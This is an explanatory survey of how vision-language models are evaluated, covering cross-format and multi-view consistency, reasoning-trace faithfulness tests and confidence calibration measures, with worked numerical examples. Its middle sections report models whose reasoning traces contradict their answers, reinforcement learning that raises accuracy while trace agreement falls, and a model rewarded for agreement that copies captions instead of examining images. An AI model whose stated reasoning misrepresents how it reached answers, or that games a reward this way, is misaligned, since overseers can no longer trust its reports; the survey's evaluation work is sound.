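A model's score can differ between question formats. InternVL-3.5-8B chose the right MMMU option 57.73% of the time, but it accepted that option and rejected all the others in only 26.45% of cases. Some of this gap may come from the questions, because an option can be the best of four without being clearly right by itself.

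Decisiveness also affects the score. A model that gives every reply in a two-image group a probability of 0.5 gets a VL-LCM of 0.5, even though its probabilities favor neither answer. All 11 models scored lower than that on *NaturalBench*, where the highest score was 0.48. A confident model that contradicts itself scores close to 0, so it can rank below the undecided model. Testers should report the undecided model's score for comparison, which is about 0.35 when there are four options.

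Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a biased model can be consistently wrong. They selected answers with strong support in both formats. For models with an average VL-LCM above 0.3, mostly over 80% of these answers were correct, so many consistent answers could still be wrong. The method also needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't return. Estimating them from repeated runs is possible but expensive, because each four-option item becomes five questions.

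### Different views of one scene

Two photographs of a room can differ without contradicting each other. If a vase appears in only one, it may be outside the frame of the other. The photographs contradict each other only if the one without the vase shows the place where it should be.

Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) built 300 image pairs around this distinction for *OneScene-Bench*. For each pair, they took two views of a real scene and used an image generator to add an object or visual flaw to one of them. In half of the pairs, the edited area was visible in both views, so the pictures contradicted each other. In the other half, it was visible in only one view, so the pictures were compatible. Annotators checked every pair. Every pair contains an edit, so spotting an edit isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

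Twelve models judged whether the views were compatible, and their accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.7%. Random guessing on the 300 balanced items would usually score between about 44% and 56%, so no model clearly beat chance. GPT-5.5 scored 54.3% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 49.0%. Two other models scored exactly 50% because they answered "yes" every time.

The recent models did well on another task that used two pictures. When asked which of two objects was closer to a third, GPT-5.5 scored 92.7% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 89.7%. But a model could still fail the compatibility test because it overlooks the edit, or because it treats two views of the same room as compatible even when an object is missing from one. A tester could separate these explanations by first asking whether the added object is visible in each picture.

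Counting questions test more directly whether a model connects the views. If one photograph shows three chairs and the other four, and two chairs appear in both, the room has 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 chairs. The model has to work out which chairs are the same, because each view has chairs that the other lacks. If one view contained every chair, the model could get the right answer by taking the larger count.

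All twelve models were more accurate on questions where both views showed the same objects than on questions where each view showed some objects that the other did not. Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy fell from 81.5% on the first kind to 50.0% on the second, and GPT-5.5's fell from 70.0% to 38.5%.

Part of the drop is because the second kind of question is harder to guess. Without any images, Qwen3-VL-32B got 37.5% of the first kind right, but only 7.0% of the second. With images, it scored 70.0% and 34.0%. The earlier correction for text-only scores, with these no-image scores as the guessing rate, gives an estimated 52% of the first kind answered from the images and 29% of the second. This reduces the gap from 36 points to 23, which is still large.

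Suhas and colleagues also asked four of the models to count the objects in each view separately. When each view had objects missing from the other, InternVL3.5-38B's combined count equalled the larger of its two separate counts in 51.0% of cases and their sum in 11.0%. The model often seems to have taken the larger count without adding the objects visible only in the other view.

These separate counts also let evaluators check consistency without an answer key. The combined count can't be smaller than the larger of the two counts or greater than their sum. If a model counts three chairs in one view and four in the other, its answer for the room must be between four and seven. Any other answer contradicts its counts, although an answer within the range may still be wrong.

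## Checking whether the stated reasoning matches the answer

People who rely on a model's reasoning trace usually assume that its conclusion matches the model's answer, that its steps describe the image accurately, and that it describes what caused the answer. Any one of these assumptions can be false when the other two are true, so each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
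|---|---|---|
| The trace ends in the answer given | A person or a judge model (a language model used as a grader) compares the two | Whether the steps are true, and whether the answer came from them |
| Each step is true of the image | A person or a judge model checks every statement about the image | Whether the answer depended on those statements |
| The trace describes what caused the answer | The tester changes the image, the prompt or the trace and sees whether the answer changes accordingly | Whether the original answer came about in the same way |

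Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, give examples in which a correct answer contradicts the model's reasoning trace or a wrong answer agrees with it. One model's trace concluded that a room had one curtain, but the model answered "two", which was correct. In another case, the prompt falsely stated that a picture contained no bananas. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly counted four in its trace, then treated the user's statement as a premise and answered "zero", which was wrong but consistent with the trace's reasoning.

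### Misleading text on models trained to reason

Zhao and colleagues used simple questions about counting, direction and distance to test reasoning-answer agreement in five open-weight models: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. Different teams built these models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using reinforcement learning, which has a model write many responses and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The researchers call agreement "faithfulness" but state that they did not measure what happens inside the model.

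| Condition | Text that the tester adds | Disclaimer in a second version |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking suppressed | A ready-made trace with no content, ending "This should be the final answer." | None |
| Misleading opening | The first sentences of the trace, including a false statement about the image | "But I think" |
| Misleading caption | A false caption before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs." | "But I could be wrong" |

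Suppressing the trace changed accuracy little on the five main benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one, with changes between −2.3 and +6.2 points. ViGoRL-Spatial did better without a trace on all five. On three broader benchmarks, some models lost more, up to 6.4 points. The models therefore mostly didn't need traces to answer simple spatial questions accurately, though they may still use a trace when they write one, and they became less certain without traces.

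Misleading openings and captions substantially lowered accuracy, and the disclaimers recovered part of the loss. Zhao and colleagues also tried the caption "This is an image" to check that the extra text itself was not the problem. That caption barely changed accuracy. Correct captions raised accuracy, and adding a disclaimer to them lowered it again. The models responded to what the text said and to any doubt expressed about it, whether or not the doubt was justified.

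Whether a misleading caption or a misleading opening does more harm depends on the model. In a separate task, each model had to draw a box around a described object while the added text pointed to the wrong side of the picture. For SpaceR, the average overlap with the correct box fell by 39% with a misleading caption and by 80% with a misleading opening. For Video-R1, it fell by 52% with the caption and by 19% with the opening.

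Some answers stayed correct even though their traces reached a different conclusion. For example, SpaceR received an opening that placed some yellow apples at the top of a picture. Its trace concluded that they were at the top, but it correctly answered "bottom right". With misleading captions, correct answers with disagreeing traces made up roughly 10–15% of all responses, and disagreement was more common with misleading openings. The models that kept their accuracy best also contradicted their own traces most, even without misleading text. Someone who reads only the answers would prefer those models, even though their traces are the least useful for checking an answer.

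The closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) lost less accuracy, and their traces agreed with their answers more often, with Gemini 3.1 Pro doing best. However, the comparison is uneven because Zhao and colleagues could write the opening of an open model's trace directly, but could only ask the closed models to continue from a given opening. OpenAI and Google also hide the original trace, so the judge read reasoning that the closed models were asked to write in their visible replies. These models may have settled on an answer before writing that reasoning, and an explanation written afterwards will usually agree with the answer.

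### How reliable the judge is

Qwen3-32B judged whether each trace's final conclusion matched the answer, ignoring any different conclusions earlier in the trace. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B then judged the same responses. All three models gave the same verdict on 89–94% of responses, depending on the benchmark, with a chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.81 to 0.88.

To check for shared mistakes, Zhao and colleagues also had people label 600 responses, with three labelers per response. In 175 responses, the majority found that the reasoning disagreed with the answer. Qwen3-32B missed 8 of these (4.6%) and wrongly flagged 41 of the other 425 (9.6%).

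Those false flags matter most when real disagreement is rare. If the judge misses a share m of real disagreements and wrongly flags a share f of agreeing traces, a measured rate M corresponds to a true rate of

D = (M − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the 600 labelled responses, M is 34.7% and D is 29.2%, which matches the human count. At a measured rate of 15%, D would be only about 6%. Judge error could therefore explain part of the disagreement found with misleading captions, a condition the human check did not cover.

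How a tester counts missing text can matter even more. Zhao and colleagues instructed their judge to count an empty trace as agreeing, so a model that writes no reasoning would pass. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts a trace without a conclusion as disagreeing. For one model on MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, it reports disagreement of 15.8% in one place and 60.7% in another, probably because only the second figure includes responses with no extractable answer. A tester should count missing traces and missing answers separately.

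### What accuracy hides

Cao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual puzzles. They rewarded both for correct answers in the required format, and one also for reasoning that agreed with its answer. GPT-5 then judged this agreement on the PuzzleVQA benchmark. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| Training and answer | Trace agrees | Trace disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
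| Standard reward, correct | 62.55 | 12.90 | 75.45 |
| Standard reward, wrong | 20.95 | 3.60 | 24.55 |
| Agreement reward added, correct | 73.55 | 2.85 | 76.40 |
| Agreement reward added, wrong | 22.65 | 0.95 | 23.60 |

The accuracies differ by one point, but the share of responses that are both correct and in agreement with their traces differs by 11.

The table also lets us calculate bounds on the traces' accuracy. If a correct answer disagrees with its trace, the trace must have reached a wrong conclusion or none, but if a wrong answer disagrees, the trace might have been right. With the standard reward, the traces therefore reached the right conclusion in between 62.55% and 66.15% (62.55 + 3.60) of cases, compared with 75.45% for the answers, so a reader who trusted the trace over the answer would be wrong more often.

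Here too, disagreement is a poor indicator of a wrong answer. The standard model was right in 78% of the responses whose traces disagreed (12.90 of 16.50) and in 75% of those whose traces agreed, so discarding the disagreeing responses would not have made the remaining answers more accurate.

### When developers train on agreement

Standard reinforcement learning rewards the final answer, so a response with a correct answer and a contradictory reasoning trace receives the full reward, and training makes the whole response more likely. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to observe this process. Accuracy rose during training, while agreement between the trace and the answer generally fell, even on ordinary questions. They warn that results varied greatly between random seeds, sometimes more than between sets of training data.

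Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found the same pattern with the same base model and different training data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of responses that had a correct answer and a trace that matched it rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the net gain was in correct answers that did not match their traces.

Rewarding agreement can reverse this. When Zhao and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer only if the trace agreed with it, accuracy and agreement stayed close together. Cao and colleagues found that results depend on how the agreement reward is combined with the reward for correct answers. Adding an agreement score to the total reward cut disagreement on PuzzleVQA to 0.55%, but on three of five benchmarks accuracy was lower than with no agreement reward. Scaling the two rewards separately left more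 disagreement (3.4%) but gave higher accuracy on all five.

Zhao and colleagues had also tried training on altered examples. Each question had a 40% chance of coming with extra text, which was equally likely to be a correct caption, a false caption, a correct opening or a false opening. This training brought accuracy with misleading captions close to its normal level and helped less with misleading openings, but it did not stop agreement from falling.

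Combining the altered examples with the agreement reward made training unstable, and it often collapsed in early attempts. One resulting model was given a picture of carrot sticks captioned as celery. Its entire trace repeated the caption, and it answered "celery sticks". A model trained on altered examples without the agreement reward wrote its own description of the picture and answered "carrot sticks". Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct captions caused the problem, because a model can earn the full reward by copying a correct caption into both the trace and the answer without examining the picture, and it then copies false captions too.

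A high agreement score is therefore weak evidence if the developer trained on agreement. The celery response would pass, and so would a one-line trace that restates the answer. A tester should report agreement alongside accuracy, use both true and false captions, and choose a judge that had no role in training. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, a small classifier trained on GPT-5's labels supplied the reward, and GPT-5 also graded the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to how GPT-5 labels agreement.

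Jia and colleagues got their best result by having gpt-oss-20b rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning. Accuracy reached 55.9%, and 54.7% of responses had both a correct answer and a trace that agreed with it. But gpt-oss-20b received only text, so it could reward a coherent trace that described the image wrongly.

### Checking the steps against the image

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut et al., 2025) checks whether traces describe the image correctly. A judge model first writes its own detailed description of the image. It then splits the trace into steps and labels each one as perception ("there are three cups") or reasoning ("so one is left over"). The method checks only the perception steps against the image, since a reasoning step can be valid whatever the image shows.

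Uppaal and colleagues compared four judges with two human annotators on 300 traces. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.93 with the annotators when labeling which steps described perception, but only 0.69 when labeling whether those steps were true. Asking it to explain its labels lowered the 0.69 to 0.65. To check these steps, the judge has to perceive the image correctly, and one biased toward four-legged dogs may approve a wrong count of a dog's legs. Using images whose contents the tester already knows, such as the altered images described earlier, avoids some of this problem.

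Uppaal and colleagues found only a weak relationship between true steps and correct answers. Some correct answers followed false descriptions, and some wrong answers followed accurate descriptions but faulty reasoning. A tester who wants to know which part of a model needs work should therefore record whether each step is true as well as whether the answer is correct.

### Changing the image or adding a cue

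Even when a model's stated steps are true and lead to its answer, it may have reached the answer some other way and produced the steps afterward. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests for this by asking a model for an answer and then for the visual feature behind it. An image editor changes that feature, and the model answers and explains again. For example, if the model calls someone a doctor because of a stethoscope, the edit might replace the stethoscope with headphones. The model passes if its new answer fits the change and its new explanation mentions it.

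On 120 questions, average scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores also depended on the judge model, which both chose the edits and graded the answers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B as judge lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.67 to 0.56, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score under the original judge. A model can also fail the test when its stated reasoning is accurate. Someone in a white coat may still look like a doctor without the stethoscope, so the answer can reasonably stay the same even if the stethoscope had contributed to it.

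Testers can add a cue that may influence the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, took 50 pictures of polygons that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly and added marks suggesting a wrong colour. The model chose that colour in 44 cases, and 40 of those traces did not mention the marks. When the prompt also suggested the wrong colour in words, the model chose it in 49 cases, and only 6 of those traces mentioned neither cue.

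The traces mentioned the cues more often, even though the answers had become worse. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 had traces that named only the written hint, so a test that accepts a mention of either cue would hide how often the traces left out the marks. The newer Qwen3.5-9B chose the wrong colour in 8 of 48 cases with the marks alone and in 24 with both cues, and all 24 traces mentioned a cue. Testers should therefore score whether a model follows a cue separately from whether it mentions the cue.

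### Editing or shortening the trace

With an open-weight model, a tester can edit the reasoning trace. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this with two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about scans. They changed one clinical detail in each model's own trace, such as "left" to "right", and checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited trace implied. They presented the edited text either as evidence in the prompt or as the trace the model had just written.

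| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edited text given as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text in place of the trace | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Edits of left or right only, in place of the trace | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the trace without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the clinical details. The figures for left and right come from only 29 and 38 questions, but confusing the two could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. When the edited text was presented as evidence, replacing the scan with a grey rectangle made both models change their answers more often, by 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma.

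In earlier medical work described by Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and others altered the input instead. They added a false opinion attributed to a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on a chest X-ray, and found that text changed the explanations more than marks on the image did.

Bhowal and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that a trace that passes their test is what produced the answer. Suppose a model detects an enlarged heart in an image, reaches the answer "yes" and then generates a trace that describes the heart as enlarged. If a tester changes the trace to "normal" and the answer becomes "no", the edited text has determined the new answer, but the original "yes" may have come straight from the image. LLaVA-Med's traces averaged only 11 words, and changing whether a finding is present often comes close to stating the answer.

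Cutting the reasoning trace short at different points shows when the answer stops changing. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to answer after each step. A model's final answer was often already its leading answer before the trace began or within the first few steps. On diagram-based mathematics problems, models trained to reason became more accurate as they received more of their trace, while accuracy for the others barely changed. Later steps can therefore matter in some models and have little effect in others.

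Some reasoning traces also contain images, such as enlarged crops. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, altered the visual and written parts separately and concluded that the visual parts were unfaithful. They attribute this to a training reward that encouraged models to include visual material whether or not it was correct.

None of these tests identifies the internal process behind the original answer. If editing the reasoning changes the answer, the edited part can influence it, but that doesn't establish that it caused the original answer. The answer may also stay the same because it had several sufficient causes. Tracing the process requires experiments on the network's internals, and even those can be inconclusive. Rahimiakbar and colleagues transferred internal states between runs and could read out answers that depended on the cue, but they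 do not claim that this shows how the cue produced the original error. With closed models, testers can't edit or shorten the hidden trace, so they can't directly test whether the answer depends on it.

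## Scoring confidence against correctness

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer. It can come from the model's own statement, token probabilities or agreement between runs. To check how well confidence matches correctness, a tester needs only each answer's confidence score and whether the answer was right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about photographs. It answers 60 with confidence 0.9 and gets 42 right (70%), and answers the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 26 right (65%). Its overall accuracy is 68%.

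### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers:

ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14

The average confidence minus the accuracy, 0.78 − 0.68 = +0.10, shows that the model is overconfident overall. ECE does not show this because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

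The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² + 26 × 0.4² + 14 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.242

Lower is better, and the 18 confident mistakes account for 60% of the total. If an answer has a true chance t of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t)

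This is lowest when p = t, so overstating or understating confidence can't improve a model's expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking quality. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 68 × 32 = 2,176 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 42 × 14 = 588 of them, and 1,120 are ties, so

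AUROC = (588 + 560) / 2,176 ≈ 0.53

Random confidence would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

Now suppose the model gives the same answers but states a confidence of 0.68 every time. Its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, both better than before. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every correct answer now ties with every incorrect one. Correcting the original confidences to 0.70 and 0.65 would keep the ranking and also bring the ECE to 0, but the Brier score would be 0.217, barely better than with a constant 0.68.

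### What a threshold for rejecting answers achieves

Many systems accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. The share of answers accepted is the coverage, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In the example, accepting only the 0.9 answers gives 60% coverage and a risk of 18/60, or 30%. Accepting every answer gives a risk of 32%, so a person would have to review 40 answers to lower the risk by two percentage points.

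Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives too much weight to a few very confident mistakes. If the most confident answer is wrong, the curve starts at 100% risk. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the area improved even though accuracy and AUROC both got worse.

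They propose dividing the accepted mistakes by all answers, including the rejected ones. This generalised risk is 18/100 = 0.18 at 60% coverage and 0.32 at full coverage. If ties are broken at random, the curve consists of straight lines, and the area under it (AUGRC) is

½ × 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × (0.18 + 0.32)/2 = 0.154

Averaged over all levels of coverage, 15.4% of the answers would be accepted mistakes. Random ranking would give 0.160 and perfect ranking 0.051. The same number follows from accuracy a and AUROC:

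AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

In tests of 13 confidence scores for image classifiers, switching to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets.

The prediction rejection ratio measures how much of the possible improvement over random rejection a confidence score achieves. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it so that the best possible ranking gets 1, a random ranking gets 0 and a worse-than-random ranking gets a negative value. If a person corrects every rejected answer, the ratio in the example is (0.160 − 0.154)/(0.160 − 0.051), or about 0.055. When answers are marked only as right or wrong, the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it provides no information beyond AUROC.

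Other papers calculate the ratio differently. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the average quality of the answers that remain, which gives 0.058 here. *ReDAct* (2026) also stops at 50% rejection, which gives 0.052. The differences are small in this example, but testers should still state which version they used.

### Scores that improve because accuracy does

The next table compares the example with three models that always state the same confidence.

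| Measure | Example: 0.9 or 0.6, 68% right | Always 0.68, 68% right | Always 0.9, 68% right | Always 0.9, 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.242 | 0.218 | 0.266 | 0.130 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.154 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| Prediction rejection ratio (higher is better) | 0.055 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

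In the last two columns, the models express confidence in exactly the same way, but ECE, the Brier score and AUGRC all improve with accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that a model with accuracy a that always states confidence q has an ECE of |a − q| and a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). In 40 comparisons of text-only models, they found that the larger a model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (correlation −0.67).

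They propose three fairer comparisons. The simplest uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the questions in their tests. Another has both models rate the same set of candidate answers. The third reweights the stronger model's answers to match the weaker model's accuracy. To lower an accuracy of 85% to 68%, each right answer counts 0.68/0.85 = 0.8 times and each wrong one 0.32/0.15 ≈ 2.1 times. If both models always give a confidence of 0.9, each then has an ECE of 0.22. The model with the better raw score often did worse under these controls.

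Reweighting can make the stronger model look miscalibrated when it isn't. If it always states 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE after reweighting is 0.17. The reweighted score is useful for comparing how two models assign confidence to right and wrong answers, but the raw ECE shows whether a user can rely on the stated confidence.

The Brier score also needs careful interpretation because it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private, text-only questions with four options each. It named Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated, but that model had the same Brier score, 0.103, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was the most accurate at 82.7%. The paper's stronger evidence is that five models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, did worse than 0.1875, the score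 for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

### Bins and small samples

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all 100 answers from the example into one bin would make the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel, lowering the ECE from 0.14 to 0.10. Using many narrow bins leaves few answers in each, so chance produces gaps even when the model is well calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model with 60 answers at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.04, or about 0.10 if its 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins.

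*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the bound on this bias shrinks with the cube root of the number of test answers, so halving the bound takes eight times as many answers. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a classifier to estimate the calibration curve, but the result depends on how well that classifier works.

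To see how much ECE varies by chance, a tester can simulate a perfectly calibrated model by randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its stated confidence, then calculating the ECE. Repeating both steps a thousand times gives a range, and an observed ECE inside that range is no evidence of miscalibration. AUROC doesn't use bins, but it still needs enough right and wrong answers. In the example, its margin of error is about ±0.10, so a score of 0.53 can't be distinguished from random ranking, which scores 0.50.

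### Conformal prediction

Instead of attaching a number to one answer, conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. Set aside questions with known answers, say 99, and record the probability that the model gives each option.
2. Score each question by how poorly the model rated the correct option, for example as 1 minus its probability.
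3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n questions and a permitted error rate α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set includes the first two.

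The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the 99 others, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct option. (The share of sets that include the correct option is also called coverage, which is different from the share of answers accepted.) The guarantee holds even for a poor model with inaccurate probabilities, but, as *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the sets will be small.

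Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, used set size to compare 18 vision-language models on six multiple-choice datasets. They used half of each dataset to set the threshold and half for testing, with a 90% target and three scoring functions:

- LAC is 1 minus the option's probability, as above.
- APS adds up the probabilities of all options that the model rates at least as likely as this one, including the option itself.
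- The margin score is described as the gap between the two most likely options. As printed, the formula gives every option the same score, so each set would contain all the options or none. The reported results rule this out, so the software must have calculated something else.

Coverage was close to or above 90% in most cases. LAC usually gave the smallest sets, partly because APS often exceeded the coverage target. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, InternVL3-8B's LAC sets averaged 1.0 option with 92.2% coverage, while its APS sets averaged 2.8 with 98.8%. On MMMU-Pro, which has up to ten options, the same model's LAC sets averaged 6.8 options, and a set that large can be of little use even if it meets the coverage guarantee.

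In Azad and colleagues' study, larger models generally had smaller prediction sets, but they were also more accurate, and higher accuracy alone shrinks the sets. The correlation between accuracy and set size was about −0.75. Azad and colleagues conclude that larger models estimate their own uncertainty better, but the study doesn't show this gain separately from the gain in accuracy.

Azad and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write out a likelihood for each option. GPT-4o mini has the same reported accuracy, coverage and set size on all six datasets, and so does Claude Haiku 4.5. Six separate tests would almost never produce this, so those rows should be ignored until someone corrects them.

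### What the 90% guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only on average across questions. Sets that include the right answer for all of 80 easy questions and half of 20 hard ones reach 90% coverage, though people most need help with the hard questions.

The guarantee also requires new data that resemble the held-out data. When Azad and colleagues set the threshold on MMMU-Pro and tested on MMMU or on medical questions, coverage fell to 83%, although it averaged 92.8% over all such transfers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each diagnosis is can break the guarantee even if the images look the same. Changing the model's settings can also break it. For eight small text models, *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports coverage of 90.2% with matching settings,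 but this coverage did not hold when the settings changed.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) shows both limits in a test of CLIP and two similar models, which match an image to a list of labels and don't write answers. With thresholds set on photographs, overall coverage on sketches was about 86%, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had none. Raising the target to 99.9% lifted coverage of CLIP's worst class only to 31%, with sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels. Accuracy and confidence on the photographs barely predicted which classes would fail, so a tester needs labelled examples of the new kind of image to find them.

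### Two medical tests

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods for scoring confidence on 12 vision-language models. The 1,680 multiple-choice questions were split evenly across eight types of medical image, such as MRI and endoscopy. Accuracy was low, from 33.9% to 47.0%.

The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best scores for ranking correct answers above wrong ones on 11 of the 12 models, with a top AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Yet its ECE was above 0.5 for both versions of MedGemma, a medical model. No score was consistently best for calibration. This may be partly because several of the eight scores have no upper limit, so Fazla and colleagues rescaled them to fit between 0 and 1. The most confident answer in the test then gets a score of 1, even though it may be wrong. AUROC is unaffected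 because rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B had its best results on MRI, where it was right 69.3% of the time. On endoscopy and tissue slides, its accuracy was 32–34%, its ECE was about 0.40 and its AUROC was at most about 0.60. The low AUROC is more informative than the high ECE, because a fall in accuracy automatically raises an overconfident model's ECE. It shows that confidence was least useful for finding mistakes on the types of image where the model made the most. Molmo-7B showed the opposite pattern, with its letter probability ranking answers better on the types of image where accuracy was lower.

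Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, while average confidence hardly changed. A hospital that relied on a confidence threshold would miss many of these errors. Confidence on the original question still helped predict which right answers would become wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter probability had an AUROC of 0.65 on this task, and 0.80 when the new option was added without removing the correct one.

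The best method for correcting a model's calibration on one dataset may not be the best for a hospital with different data. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight CLIP-type classifiers on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. It ranked seven calibration methods by ECE on familiar data, then again on data from other sources. Over 30 comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven methods are too few for any one comparison to be reliable, but an average near zero means that a method's rank on the original data was a poor guide to its rank on new data.

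One classifier's ECE on retinal photographs rose from 0.04 to 0.34 as its accuracy fell from 69% to 33%. On chest X-rays, MedCLIP's accuracy rose from 66% to 79% on the new data, but its ECE also rose, from 0.24 to 0.29. So even if a model's accuracy stays the same or improves at a new hospital, its calibration may have worsened. These classifiers choose from fixed labels, so the figures may not apply to models that answer in text.

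### Choosing a measure

If users will see the model's probability, calibration matters most. The tester should report expected calibration error (ECE) with the number of bins and the accuracy in each, because a user who reads "90%" needs to know how often such answers are right. The Brier score is a useful addition, but it can't replace comparing stated confidence with accuracy.

A threshold for referring answers to a person depends on how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, a point Fazla and colleagues also make. AUROC is enough to choose between confidence scores for the same set of answers. The tester should set the threshold on one sample and report coverage and selective risk on another, separately for each important type of image.

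AUGRC is the best single number for ranking models as complete systems that can reject answers, because it improves both when a model makes fewer mistakes and when it better detects the ones it still makes. To compare only how well each model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the tester should use AUROC and report accuracy beside it. The tester should not use raw ECE to rank models with unequal accuracy.

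## Choosing where the confidence score comes from

The measures so far require a confidence score, which a tester can get from the probability of the answer's tokens, the model's yes/no check of its own answer, a confidence the model states, or agreement among repeated answers. These sources can give the same answer very different scores, and reasoning before answering affects each differently.

### One answer, four scores

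Suppose a model says that the car in a photograph is "dark red".

The token probability is the chance the model gave to writing exactly that answer. For an answer of L tokens, with x standing for the image and question, it is

P(answer) = P(token 1 | x) × P(token 2 | x, token 1) × … × P(token L | x, earlier tokens)

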